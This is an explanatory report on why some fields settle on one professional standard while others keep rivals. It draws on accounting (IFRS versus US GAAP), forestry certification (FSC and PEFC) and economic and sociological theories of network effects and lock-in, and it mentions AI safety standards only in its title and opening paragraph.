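# When one professional standard comes to dominate a field, and what that suggests for AI safety standards

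## What is a professional standard, and when is one dominant?

A professional standard is a published set of rules or principles that people in a field expect organisations to follow, whether or not the law requires it. Accountants, foresters, archivists and chemical manufacturers all work to such standards. Some fields have settled on one standard that nearly everyone accepts, while others have had several competing standards for decades. In artificial intelligence (AI), companies, governments and standards bodies are all writing rules for safe development, and no single set has become dominant.

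Accounting and forestry show how widely fields can differ in the extent to which one standard dominates. A group of companies listed in Paris must prepare its consolidated accounts (the accounts of the group as a whole) under the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), in the version the European Union has adopted (IFRS Foundation, 2016). A company listed in Sydney follows largely the same rules, because Australia has built IFRS into its own accounting standards (IFRS Foundation, 2017). However, the accounts of each individual French company still follow the national code, and the EU allows two optional departures from the international text, which the IFRS Foundation (2024), the non-profit organisation behind the standards, says affect few companies. Australia had yet to adopt two recent international standards at the last count by Grant Thornton, an accounting firm. Even so,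 an investor who can read the French group's accounts can also read the Australian company's group accounts.

Unlike the accountants, a timber firm in either country can choose between standards. It can seek a certificate of responsible forestry from the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) or the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), or pay for both.

### Who writes standards, and what gives them force

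International standards bodies define "standard" more narrowly than most people do. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and its electrical counterpart IEC define it as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules or guidelines for common and repeated use (quoted by HZN, the Croatian standards institute). At ISO, national standards bodies vote on each draft. In the joint ISO/IEC committee for information technology, at least 75% of those voting must approve it, according to ISO/IEC (1994). Many influential standards never go through a process like this. *International standards and "private standards"* (ISO, 2010) accepts that private standards may suit their purpose perfectly well, but argues that they lack the disciplines of formal international ones. The everyday sense is more useful for comparing fields, because the formal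 definition would exclude FSC, a major forestry standard.

Government agencies write some standards, as the Australian Accounting Standards Board does. Professional bodies write codes and technical guidance for their members. Industry groups also write standards, as large computer makers did for working conditions at their suppliers. Multi-stakeholder bodies bring companies together with campaigners and other interested parties. The classic case is the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which has more than 1,200 members in over 90 countries, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The political scientists Fransen and Conzelmann (2015) point out in *Fragmented or cohesive transnational private regulation of sustainability standards* that firms have only a third of the decision-making power because FSC is divided into environmental, social and economic chambers.

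These categories overlap. *The multiplicity of international corporate social responsibility standards* (Fransen, Kolk and Rivera-Santos, 2019) lists seven types of standard in that field alone and acknowledges that the list is untidy, because some types differ by who governs them and others by territory or formality. One of the seven is the meta-standard, a set of rules for judging other standards. PEFC largely works this way, assessing national forestry schemes and endorsing those that meet its benchmark. The IFRS Foundation is also a hybrid, a private organisation whose trustees answer to a board of public authorities.

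A standard is not binding on its own, and the most direct way to give it force is legal recognition, in which a law or regulator names it as a requirement or as accepted proof of compliance. For example, a 2002 EU regulation made IFRS compulsory for listed groups from 2005, but each new international standard must still be adopted into EU law. The European Commission first asks an advisory group, EFRAG, for advice and a study of the likely effects. It then drafts a regulation, which needs the support of a committee of national experts and favourable opinions from the European Parliament and the Council. The regulation takes effect only after the Commission publishes it in the EU's Official Journal. Australia has a shorter process, in which the national board votes on the standard and Parliament can disallow it. As a result, a compiled standard from the Australian Accounting Standards Board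 (2025) appears in the federal register of legislation even though it contains a private foundation's copyright material.

In a looser arrangement, a regulator accepts a standard as proof of compliance. PEFC's *Annual Review* (2026) reports that the European Commission now recognises a PEFC scheme under the EU's renewable energy directive, so companies can use the scheme to show that they meet the directive's sustainability criteria.

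Contracts can have a similar effect without legislation. A retailer can make a certificate a condition of purchase, and a trade association can make a standard a condition of membership. Many national chemical associations require members to adopt Responsible Care, the industry's health, safety and environment programme, as Fransen and Conzelmann describe. A small chemical firm that wants to belong has little choice but to adopt it.

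Certification is a written confirmation by an outside auditor that an organisation meets a standard. It lets buyers rely on the standard without visiting the forest or factory. Forestry uses one certificate for forest management and another, the chain-of-custody certificate, for the firms that handle the timber on its way to the shop. In accreditation, a separate body checks that certifiers are competent to issue certificates. For FSC, that body is Assurance Services International. Some standards do not require outside auditors. An organisation can declare its own conformity with ISO 14001, ISO's environmental management standard. The Ethical Trading Initiative, a British programme for labour standards in supply chains, asks its members to report and learn but issues no certificates.

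Professional training also helps a standard become dominant, though more slowly than law or contract. In 2017 the Australian Accounting Standards Board reviewed its move to IFRS and listed, as a main benefit, the ability of accountants and readers of accounts to take their skills from one country or sector to another. Once a generation of practitioners has learned a standard, replacing it means retraining them.

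### Three tests of dominance

A standard is dominant when most of a field uses it, regulators or buyers accept it, and it has no serious rival for the same purpose. A standard can meet some of these criteria and not others, and even a single criterion can support two different conclusions.

A standard's share of users depends on what one counts. At the end of 2025, PEFC had 296.0 million hectares of certified forest (PEFC, 2026), against 171.4 million for FSC. But FSC leads among the firms that process and trade the wood, with 68,037 chain-of-custody certificates to PEFC's 13,977. Geography explains part of the difference. More than half of PEFC's area is in North America, mostly under a single programme in Canada, but the region holds only 436 of its chain-of-custody certificates. Adding the two areas together would count some forest twice, because many owners hold both certificates. The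 two organisations jointly estimated the overlap at about 95 million hectares in mid-2020 (PEFC, 2021).

Accounting has a milder version of the same problem. More than 140 jurisdictions require companies to apply IFRS, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). An older count by the same organisation found that just over half of the domestic companies on 85 stock exchanges used IFRS, according to World Accounting Report's *Half of listed companies use IFRS*. It is fair to say that nearly every country uses IFRS and that about half of listed companies do, but the two descriptions give very different impressions of how dominant it is.

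Wide use of a standard does not guarantee its acceptance. In Germany, PEFC certification had reached more than 70% of the forest area by 2020, according to the country's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt. Yet one German government's coalition agreement set FSC or Naturland, a much smaller scheme, as the minimum for federally owned forest, so PEFC, the country's most widely used certificate, did not qualify. Public owners differ, though, and the state of Hesse withdrew more than 340,000 hectares of its forest from FSC. Buyers' acceptance also changes. PEFC-certified wood can now earn credits under the latest version of LEED, a widely used rating system for green buildings.

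A dominant standard has no live rival, meaning another standard that an organisation could pick for the same purpose and still satisfy its buyers or regulators. By this measure neither of the main forestry standards, FSC and PEFC, is dominant, even though ITTO (2024), the international organisation for tropical timber, put PEFC's share of the world's certified forest at 65%. Double certification also suggests this, because an owner would be unlikely to pay for two audits if one certificate satisfied every buyer and regulator. In Britain, official statistics in *Area of forestry land under certified sustainable management schemes* (2025) show that all certified woodland falls under FSC or PEFC, and much of it under both.

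A claim that a standard is dominant means little unless it specifies for whom, where and for what purpose. In accounting, for example, a French group listed in Paris must use IFRS for its consolidated accounts. An American group listed there can use US rules instead, because the EU treats the accounting rules of the United States, Japan, China, Canada and South Korea as equivalent to IFRS and lets foreign companies use them. IFRS therefore dominate the reporting of European listed groups, but worldwide they are the leading standard with a strong rival.

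A standard may have no rival because hardly anyone wants to use it or anything like it. So the lack of a rival is evidence of dominance only if a large share of the field also uses the standard.

### Four ways a field can be fragmented

A field is fragmented when two or more standards for the same purpose compete for the same organisations. Fransen and Conzelmann compared four industries to find out why some become fragmented, and they list four forms that fragmentation can take. They count only private bodies that write rules and also see to their implementation, monitoring and enforcement. This is narrower than the everyday sense of a standard, and it excludes a single company's code of conduct and any list of principles that nobody checks.

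Rival standards are the obvious form: two or more programmes for the same industry at the global level, as with FSC and PEFC.

A global programme can also face a strong national rival. After FSC appeared, forest owners and companies in several countries set up national schemes, such as the Sustainable Forestry Initiative in the United States. Those schemes lacked international recognition until PEFC provided it. Forestry therefore moved from this form of fragmentation to rivalry between international programmes, and the two forms are harder to separate in practice than in theory.

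Divergent implementation is harder to see from outside. Everyone subscribes to one standard, but nobody oversees it effectively, and its meaning comes to vary from place to place. Responsible Care has this weakness. By 2010 chemical associations representing 60 economies had signed up to it, with a common list of fundamental features. National associations still differ in which substances and issues they collect data on and in how they check their member firms, and earlier studies found that oversight was often missing. Fransen and Conzelmann nonetheless class chemicals as a cohesive field, because they require only a single programme or a common template across national associations. That choice is defensible, but it means that "one standard" in their results describes who writes the rules and gives little information about practice in the plants.

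Finally, different standards may govern different stages of a supply chain, such as environmental rules for producing a raw material and labour rules for refining it. These standards need not compete, and a company may have to meet each one.

Fransen and Conzelmann analyse only rival standards and rival national levels. Fransen and colleagues later described how such rivalry makes it hard for buyers to tell which label to trust, subjects producers to overlapping audits, and may lead firms to drift towards the most lenient option. A minority of scholars think rival standard-setters can instead learn from one another and raise their standards.

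### Three layers at which one standard may dominate

Standards also differ in the kind of text they are, and a field can agree on one kind while it splits over another.

Some standards set a field's shared vocabulary and principles. *Standardization and related activities* (2004), a guide from ISO and IEC, provides general terms and definitions to help the bodies that use them understand one another. A company can't be certified against it because it only defines terms.

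Certifiable requirements are statements that an auditor can check an organisation against. They include FSC's rules for forest managers and management system standards such as ISO 9001. Management system standards cover how an organisation sets policies, assigns duties and checks itself, but they set no performance level for its products. IFRS also belong to this layer, although the auditor of a company's accounts issues an opinion rather than a certificate.

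Technical tests and specifications deal with the product or service itself. An early ISO definition (1976) covers documents that set out characteristics such as quality, performance, safety or dimensions, and that may include test methods. Such a specification gives a value to meet, or a procedure that two laboratories can repeat to compare their results.

Standards can share concepts and still differ in their requirements, as they did in the garment industry. Most programmes for labour conditions in garment factories drew on the conventions of the International Labour Organization, so their concepts had a good deal in common. Their requirements differed, above all on wages and the freedom to form unions. The shared principles could make the field look united, but a factory owner could still face several auditors applying different requirements.

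### The fields and their outcomes

Nine fields with long experience of standards have had quite different outcomes. The entries for electronics, chemicals and clothing follow Fransen and Conzelmann, whose evidence runs to 2013.

| Field | What the standards govern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | Accounts of listed companies | One dominant standard (IFRS) in most countries; the United States keeps its own |
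| ISO management systems | How organisations manage quality and other matters | One dominant standard for quality (ISO 9001) |
| Records management | How organisations keep their records | One leading standard for shared concepts (ISO 15489); several at other layers |
| Electronics | Labour conditions at suppliers | One private standard |
| Chemicals | Health, safety and environment | One private standard (Responsible Care), unevenly applied |
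| Forestry | Forest management and timber supply | Two global rivals (FSC and PEFC) |
| Clothing | Labour conditions at suppliers | Several rivals |
| Coffee | Growing and trading conditions | Several rivals |
| Sustainability reporting | What companies disclose about social and environmental matters | Several standards, with partial convergence |

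## Why would a field settle on one standard?

Accountants in most countries now share one leading set of rules, while foresters have two. Economists, sociologists and political scientists have proposed explanations for differences like this, often without professional standards in mind. Much of the economic work began with telephones, typewriters and video recorders, so it needs some adapting before it applies to audits and certificates.

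### The benefit of using what others use

A network benefit is the part of a standard's value to one user that comes from others using it too. Katz and Shapiro described three sources of such benefits in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). A telephone is worth more when there are more people to call. A computer is worth more when many people own the same kind, because programmers write more software for it. A car is easier to repair when the model is common enough for garages to know it well. Professional standards can offer similar benefits. An investor can compare two companies that follow the same accounting rules, and popular rules attract more textbooks, software and experienced auditors.

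In Katz and Shapiro's model, each buyer will pay a basic amount for a product plus an extra amount that grows with the number of other buyers. Buyers must choose before they know how large each network will be, and the model covers only outcomes in which their guesses prove right. The same costs and tastes can still lead to very different markets, in which all the firms sell equal amounts, a few share the market, or one has all of it. If buyers expect a firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and as a result it does.

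When the firms' products are incompatible, an equal split of the market is always possible, but a single firm can take the whole market only if the network benefit is large compared with what people would pay for the product on its own. So network benefits make dominance possible but don't guarantee it. A standard-setter has reason to collect early endorsements because they shape what everyone else expects. Researchers have since tested whether network benefits influenced countries' choice of accounting rules.

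### When does a user abandon its preferred standard?

A small model shows how strong the network benefit must be. Suppose there are two standards and each user adopts one. The standard that suits a user better gives it an extra value *d*, the fit gap. Whichever standard it adopts, the user also gains *b* times the share of all users on that standard. If the rival standard has a share *s*, staying is worth *d* + *b*(1 − *s*) and switching is worth *bs*. The user therefore switches when

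*s* > 1/2 + *d*/(2*b*).

A user with no preference (*d* = 0) simply joins the majority. The term *d*/(2*b*) is the additional share that the rival needs to overcome a preference. For a user with a fit gap of 2, the threshold falls quickly as the network benefit grows:

| Network benefit (*b*) | Rival's share at which the user switches |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | Never |
| 3 | Above 83% |
| 4 | Above 75% |
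| 10 | Above 60% |

When *b* is 2, the threshold is 100%, and no rival can have more than all the users.

A field can stay divided even when everyone would be better off using the same standard. Take *b* = 10 and *d* = 2, with half the users on each standard and everyone on the one they prefer. Each user gets 2 + 5 = 7. If all of them used one standard, those who preferred it would get 12 and the others 10. But no user will switch alone, because a user gains by switching only if the other standard has more than 60% of users, and it has 50%. If a regulator or a large buyer pushed a little more than a tenth of all users to switch from one standard to the other, the rest would follow voluntarily.

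Rival standards last longest when users' preferences differ and are strong. Different preferences give each standard a base of users, and strong ones keep those users from leaving. Suppose *b* is 4, standard A has 70% of users, and the remaining 30% all prefer standard B with a fit gap of 2. They would switch only if A's share passed 75%, so B survives.

Now suppose the 30% who use B differ in how strongly they prefer it. A third of them have a fit gap of 1 and switch to A at once, because A's 70% share is already above their threshold of 62.5%. That raises A's share to 80%, which is enough to move another third, whose gap is 2. A now has 90%, but the last third have a gap of 3.5 and would switch only if A passed about 94%, so B keeps 10% of the field. A leading standard can therefore grow by winning over users with mild preferences, but a few users with strong preferences can still keep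 it from taking the whole field.

Users can also adopt both standards, as many forest owners do. A second certificate is worth having if it costs less than *b* times the rival standard's share. With *b* = 4 and an even split, an owner would pay up to 2 units for it. When a second audit is cheap, users have little reason to choose between the standards, and both can survive.

### Early accidents and lock-in

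The switching model takes the starting shares as given. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur modeled how one side gets ahead in the first place. He imagined two new technologies, A and B, and a long line of users who arrive in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B, and each technology improves with each adoption. A user who prefers A will still choose B once B's lead in adopters exceeds the strength of that preference divided by the gain from each earlier adoption. If the preference is worth 10 and each adoption adds 0.5, the user chooses B when it is more than 20 adopters ahead.

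Until then everyone follows their own taste, and the lead drifts up and down at random. Eventually it passes one of the two limits. From then on every newcomer chooses the same technology and the lead only grows, which economists call lock-in.

The odds depend on how far each limit is from the start. If A's supporters keep choosing A until B leads by 60, and B's supporters keep choosing B only until A leads by 20, A wins three times in four. But nobody can tell in advance which technology will win a particular market, and the winner need not be the better one. The published version of the argument, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that the result would be hard to reverse with ordinary taxes and subsidies.

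Arthur's result depends on gains that keep growing with every adopter, so that they eventually outweigh any preference. In the switching model, the network benefit never exceeds *b*, so a strong enough preference survives. Arthur accepted that two technologies can share a market if the gains from adoption stop growing. Professional standards are probably closer to this case, since a certificate with thousands of holders already has plenty of trained auditors and gains little from the next holder. Varied needs can also allow two technologies to coexist. Cotton mills used two kinds of spinning machine side by side until the 1920s, because one was more efficient and the other could handle a wider range of cotton.

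The most famous case of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged his typewriter's keys to stop the typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were hardly more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Other inventors soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam, some with more sensible layouts. When touch typing arrived, teachers taught it on QWERTY. Typists could not easily relearn their skill, but manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

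David attributed QWERTY's dominance to three conditions. Typists' training had to match their machines, each new QWERTY typist or machine made the system cheaper for the next user, and training was hard to undo. All three have counterparts in a profession whose members learn one set of rules from the same textbooks. Being first mattered less than being available when training began, since by David's count Sholes was the fifty-second person to invent the typewriter.

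David's *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (1994) later extended the argument from machines to organisations. It compared an organisation's communication codes and channels to long-lasting equipment. Both are hard to replace, so people keep using them after the original reasons for them have gone.

### Does the wrong standard win?

David thought typists had ended up with the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival layout, patented by August Dvorak in 1932, paid for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed the records of typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. A later history, *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011), described the layout as close to the best its designers could have done in 1873 to solve a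 problem that soon disappeared.

The two critics also thought that economists were using "path dependence", the idea that early events shape later outcomes, for three different claims. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) separates them. The mildest is that early choices persist and do no harm, like the side on which a person parts their hair. A stronger claim is that a choice proves worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. The strongest is that people failed to do better even though they knew how, or could have found out. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the two milder forms are common but think the strongest is rare, because somebody usually stands to profit from preventing the mistake.

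Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate this with a numerical example of Arthur's, in which technology A pays more to the first adopters and technology B pays more once many people use it. Arthur expected A to win. They asked what would happen if each technology had an owner, as rival building sites do. With 100 expected users, A's owner could afford to spend 1,450 to attract early ones and B's owner 2,090, so B's owner could outbid A's.

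Their main historical case is the video recorder. Sony introduced Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format arrived in summer 1977 with a larger cassette and longer playing time, and it outsold Betamax within months. One format did come to dominate, as network theory would suggest, but it was the later one, and it won on a feature buyers cared about.

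Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan used experimental markets to test whether people would stay with an inferior product, and found no case in which they did, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). But a short experiment can't reproduce the years of training that David thought kept typists from switching.

Both sides of this dispute accept that a field can converge on one option and stay there, but they disagree about whether the winner is any good. The critics' optimism is somewhat less justified for professional standards, because a buyer can see how long a tape plays much more easily than whether one forestry certificate protects more wildlife than another. Many standard-setters are also non-profits that could not subsidize early adopters heavily in the hope of recovering the money later. David had warned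 that QWERTY was only an illustration and didn't establish how often such things happen.

### Agreeing on one standard, but not on which

Even people who all want a single standard may disagree about which it should be. Take two firms in the switching model, with *b* = 4 and *d* = 1. If each uses its own favourite, both get 3. If they share a standard, the firm that prefers it gets 5 and the other gets 4. Each firm would rather give in than stay divided, but would most like the other to give in. Game theorists call this problem the battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Both firms may hold out for years, leaving both worse off during that time than if either had given in.

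Negotiation can fail even when a common standard would raise total profits. In Katz and Shapiro's model, a joint standard needs the consent of every firm adopting it. Suppose the standard would raise a small firm's profit by 5 and lower a large firm's by 2, because customers could switch to the small firm without losing the benefits of the large network. The large firm will refuse unless the small one compensates it. Firms with big networks or strong reputations therefore tend to oppose compatibility, and weaker firms tend to favour it. In their survey of the field, the economists Farrell and Klemperer also conclude that firms, especially dominant ones, probably choose incompatibility too often.

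One firm can get around the veto by building a converter on its own, as Honeywell did in the 1960s with a program that let its computers run software written for IBM machines. A standard-setter can do something similar by accepting a rival's certificates or publishing a table that matches the two sets of requirements. But in *To Select or Not?*, Egyedi (2012) reviewed experience with converters in information technology and found that they make systems more complex, and often slower or less reliable. She advised governments to choose one standard when they buy such systems.

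### Copying under pressure and uncertainty

In the economic theories, users join a standard because they gain from others using it. Sociologists explain the same pattern differently. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) identifies three pressures that make organisations in the same line of work so alike. Coercive pressure comes from the state and from other organisations a firm depends on, such as a large customer. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members study the same material and carry it from one employer to the next. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, because managers who don't know what works copy organisations that seem successful.

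DiMaggio and Powell turned this into testable predictions. A field should become uniform faster when its members depend on one source of money or authority, when they deal heavily with the state, and when there are few visible models to copy. So a standard that arrives first in a field with a strong regulator and an organised profession has a good chance of becoming the only one. If a field has several prestigious models, or its regional groups look to different leaders, copying may produce several camps, each uniform within itself.

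On this view, early adopters often want to improve their work. Later ones adopt a standard to avoid seeming irresponsible, so it can keep spreading after it has stopped doing much good. Some organisations will adopt it on paper without changing their daily practice, which sociologists call decoupling. A high adoption rate is therefore weak evidence that a standard works.

A rising adoption curve can't by itself show whether firms are adopting a standard for its network benefits or copying others, but whom they follow is a better clue. We would expect firms seeking network benefits to adopt the standard that their own customers and trading partners use, and firms that are copying to follow prestigious peers, including ones they never deal with.

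### One obvious standard-setter

Political scientists study the bodies that write standards as well as the people who use them. In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli (2011) distinguish private standard-setters that compete in a market from "focal" ones, which governments and companies treat as the one obvious place to make the rules. Their examples of focal bodies are ISO and IEC for products and the International Accounting Standards Board for company accounts.

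When a field has a focal body, its members stop arguing about which standard to use and compete over what it contains. Büthe and Mattli's theory is mainly about who wins that competition. Technical expertise and money help, but a country's firms also need to hear about proposals early and agree on a position before the text is settled. Their ability to do this depends on their country's institutions. In Germany a single national body, DIN, collects the views of industry and takes them to ISO. The United States has hundreds of competing, loosely coordinated standards organisations, so American firms often learn of a proposal late and haven't agreed on a position. American firms were better placed in accounting, where the United States already had one private national board at the top of a clear hierarchy. Büthe and Mattli's surveys of company managers in the United States and Europe broadly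 support this pattern.

According to the theory, a single standard can last because the losers can hope to do better in the next revision and have little to gain from a rival text that nobody recognises. The theory explains less about how one body becomes the one everyone follows. The arrangement also depends on the losers having no alternative, and forest owners who disliked FSC's rules had one in PEFC.

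### Why new standards keep appearing

Abbott, Green and Keohane (2016), in *Organizational Ecology and Institutional Change in Global Governance*, report that private transnational regulators have multiplied while the growth of formal intergovernmental organisations has slowed. Convergence alone would have reduced the number of standard-setters over time. They draw on organisational ecology, a branch of sociology that studies organisations much as biologists study populations. It mainly examines how the environment, including the number of existing organisations, affects how many can start up and survive.

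Abbott, Green and Keohane's *Organizational Ecology and Organizational Strategies* argues that intergovernmental bodies use the authority of states to defend their territory and expand into any available space. Private bodies are more flexible and can avoid competition by looking for sparsely occupied niches, such as an issue or group of firms that nobody serves yet. The paper finds that climate governance fits this account, but presents this as evidence that the theory is plausible, not as a full test. Other scholars object that the approach neglects cooperation. *How Did Environmental Governance Become Complex?* argues that environmental campaign groups and international organisations have also helped one another to grow.

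A field can gain more organisations without becoming more fragmented, as long as their niches don't overlap. Egyedi thinks niches regularly overlap in information technology because standards bodies have a business incentive to draft new standards, while the governments, companies and citizens who have to deal with the overlap are poorly organised.

Whether overlapping standards merge depends partly on whether users' preferences are fixed. Turcotte, Reinecke and den Hond (2013), in *Explaining variation in the multiplicity of private social and environmental regulation*, compare three views. In the economic view, consumer confusion and duplicate audits create constant pressure to merge, although standards that serve separate market segments can survive. In the idealist view, standards express what social movements want, and norms converge as people talk to one another and the laxer standards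 tighten to stay credible. In the political view, standards are settlements between parties, and rival standards persist as long as the parties' interests or ideologies remain irreconcilable.

In the switching model, this is a disagreement about what happens to the fit gap. Suppose one standard has 70% of a field and the network benefit *b* is 4. If discussion between the camps cuts the gap from 2 to 1, the switching threshold drops from 75% to 62.5%, and the remaining users switch voluntarily. If the gap reflects a conflict over who pays for higher wages or for leaving trees standing, discussion may do little to reduce it, in which case the rival standard survives.

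## Why did most countries adopt one set of accounting standards while the United States kept its own?

Accounting rules first developed separately in each country, alongside its company law, courts and auditing profession. That worked while most investors bought shares at home. Once they began buying abroad, they had to learn each country's rules or pay someone who knew them.

In 1973 accountancy bodies from several countries founded the International Accounting Standards Committee to tackle this problem. Becker, Bischof and Daske (2021), in *IFRS*, a review of the academic research, write that its founders wanted to reduce the differences between national rules, whereas Pacter (2015), in a presentation to the IFRS Foundation's trustees, called a single global set of standards the original vision. The committee had no power to impose its standards. Some multinational companies, mostly European,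 adopted them voluntarily in the 1990s, but very few countries even permitted them in 2001, when the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) replaced the committee.

The new board couldn't compel companies to use its standards either. Governments could, and the European Union was the first to do so on a large scale. Its 2002 regulation required more than 6,000 companies to use IFRS from 2005. European legislators could have chosen the American rules, US GAAP (generally accepted accounting principles), which were already complete. According to Becker and colleagues, they preferred IFRS for their real or supposed flexibility. Influence probably mattered too, since the EU had played a dominant part in setting up the IASB and had little say over American rules.

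Other countries followed quickly. *Network Effects in Countries' Adoption of IFRS* (Ramanna and Sletten, 2013) tracked 92 jurisdictions over six years, counting the EU, Norway and Iceland as one because they had decided jointly.

| Position on IFRS | 2003 | 2005 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No move towards them | 61 | 48 | 30 |
| Partial adoption | 13 | 20 | 30 |
| Required for all listed companies | 18 | 24 | 32 |

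The partial adopters let companies choose IFRS, required them of only some listed companies, or rewrote national rules to resemble them.

Most jurisdictions require IFRS, but several of the largest economies do not. The IFRS Foundation has profiled 170 jurisdictions, and more than 140 of them require the standards, a number that has hardly changed for years. The Foundation's *Analysis of the IFRS jurisdiction profiles* (2018) counted 144 out of 166, and listed another 12, including Japan and Switzerland, that permitted but did not require IFRS. The 144 produced a little under half of the world's GDP, according to the Foundation's *Use of IFRS Standards around the world* (2018).

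Becker and colleagues stress that IFRS became common because governments required listed companies to use them, not because companies chose to. To explain why one standard dominates, we therefore mostly have to explain governments' decisions.

### How the United States keeps a single national standard

The United States also has a dominant accounting standard, but it is a national one. In the 1930s Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, authority over the accounts of listed companies. The SEC has left most of the standard-writing to private bodies, and since 1973 it has recognised the standards of one of them, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), as authoritative. American listed companies must follow FASB's standards, so they could not switch to a rival board's, even if those were better, unless the SEC changed its position.

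FASB also has a secure income. Federal law requires listed companies to pay fees that fund it, according to Disclosure Hub's *Fresh eyes at the SEC or kill the ISSB or else* (2025), although Republicans in Congress have threatened its budget over new rules on disclosing income tax. The IFRS Foundation has no comparable power to charge the companies that use its standards.

The United States has less reason to switch because its market is so large. SEC chair Paul Atkins says American markets account for about half of the value of the world's listed companies, as reported in Accounting Today's *SEC aims to renew global coordination of accounting, auditing standards*. An American company already shares its accounting rules with a huge pool of investors, so it has less to gain from joining an international network than a company in Ghana or Fiji.

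Even so, the two systems moved closer together for several years. Foreign companies listed in New York had to publish a reconciliation, converting their profit and equity into the figures US GAAP would have produced. Atkins, then an SEC commissioner, noted in a speech that the EU had agreed not to demand the same of American companies in Europe (IAS Plus, *SEC Commissioner discusses IFRS-US GAAP reconciliation*, 2007). The SEC (2007) then proposed to drop its requirement for companies using IFRS, and presented this as a step towards a single set of global standards. It adopted the change that year, but only for companies using the IASB's own text. Foreign companies using any other basis, including a national variant of IFRS, still had to reconcile.

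FASB and the IASB also worked together on new standards. They agreed on revenue in 2014 but ended up with separate rules on leases, credit losses, hedging and insurance. A July 2012 report by the SEC's staff had already, as Ramanna and Sletten read it, put off American adoption of the international standards indefinitely.

### Did countries adopt because others had?

Ramanna and Sletten asked why so many governments had so quickly given up accounting rules that suited their own institutions. Few of these countries had substantially changed how they enforced accounting rules, so a change in domestic conditions was an unlikely explanation. Ramanna and Sletten suspected that each new adopter made IFRS more attractive to the countries that did business with it.

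They gave each jurisdiction a yearly score of 1 for no activity on IFRS, 2 for partial adoption and 3 for full adoption. They then estimated how much each country stood to gain from joining the network:

network value = trade with countries that have fully adopted IFRS ÷ the country's own GDP

For example, a country with a GDP of 100 that trades 20 with the EU and 15 with the United States has a network value of 0 while neither partner uses IFRS, and 0.20 once the EU adopts them. Trade matters because a supplier that sells on credit may rely on its foreign customer's accounts. Comparable accounts should also help foreign investors, but data on investment between pairs of countries were too scarce to use.

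A country about to adopt IFRS may already trade differently as a result, so Ramanna and Sletten used trade figures from three years earlier. In one version they used these figures directly, and in the other they used them to predict current trade. They also compared each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of national traits that don't change.

Each figure in the table is the fraction of one step that a country moved on the three-point scale when its network value rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the sample. The estimates control for the calendar year and for rival explanations, including World Bank reviews, the presence of large audit firms, internet use and the rule of law.

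| Measure of network value | Average-sized country | Smallest quarter by GDP | Largest quarter by GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted trade | 25% | 46% | 5% |
| Predicted trade, with controls | 15% | 36% | −7% |
| Earlier trade | 15% | 20% | 9% |
| Earlier trade, with controls | 7% | 17% | −3% |

Network benefits seem to have partly influenced adoption, mainly in small countries. Even there, a large rise in network value moved a country less than halfway from one level of adoption to the next. Large countries barely responded. In 2006, the head of Ghana's chartered accountancy body said that the country had "no choice but to wake up and join the bandwagon", which fits this pattern.

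The result depends somewhat on the method. Ramanna and Sletten also tried two other statistical models, which could not control for each country's fixed traits. These supported the network effect with predicted trade but not with the earlier figures. The scoring also simplifies adoption by treating the move from no activity to partial adoption as equal to the move from partial to full adoption.

The EU's role makes the network effect harder to interpret. Among countries that had made no move towards IFRS, trade with full adopters averaged 1.7% of GDP in 2005 and 26.4% in 2006, the first year in which the EU counted as an existing adopter. When Ramanna and Sletten left out trade with the EU and its neighbours, the network effect was only weakly significant in one version and disappeared in the other. They therefore urged caution about their finding that adoption was self-reinforcing.

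This has at least two possible explanations. Each adoption may have prompted others, with the EU supplying the critical mass. Or smaller countries may have followed their largest trading partner, and would have adopted a different standard just as readily if that partner had. The study can't separate these explanations well because the EU adopted only once, as a bloc. Trade with the EU may also partly reflect its political influence, in which case some countries may have adopted under pressure as well as for convenience.

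An earlier study by the same researchers, *Why do countries adopt International Financial Reporting Standards?* (Ramanna and Sletten, 2009), gives more weight to power. It examined 102 countries outside the EU. *Why do countries adopt IFRS?*, Ramanna's summary of the work, explains that EU members were left out because the EU's decision was closely tied to the creation of the IASB. More powerful countries were less likely to adopt IFRS, which fits the idea that they had more authority to lose by handing rule-making to an international body.

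Adoption became more likely as the quality of a country's government rose from a low level, then less likely as it rose further. The researchers' explanation is that weak governments struggle to make timely decisions, while the best-governed countries tend to have good national rules that are costly to replace.

The earlier of the two studies found that a country was more likely to adopt IFRS when others in its region had, and found no evidence that its overall trade and investment mattered. The later study found no significant effect from neighbours' adoption, but it did find one from trade. The trade findings are compatible, since the later study looked specifically at trade with countries already using IFRS. The regional findings are harder to reconcile. Both studies suggest that countries influence one another, but it is unclear whether they do so mainly through trade or through regional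 ties.

Canada does not fit easily with a theory based on trade. It does most of its trade with the United States, and in 2007 it was among the large economies still using their own rules. Yet it brought IFRS into its own rules for listed companies from 2011, according to the SEC staff manual *Foreign Private Issuers & Foreign Businesses*. A country's size and trading partners evidently do not fully determine which standards its government chooses.

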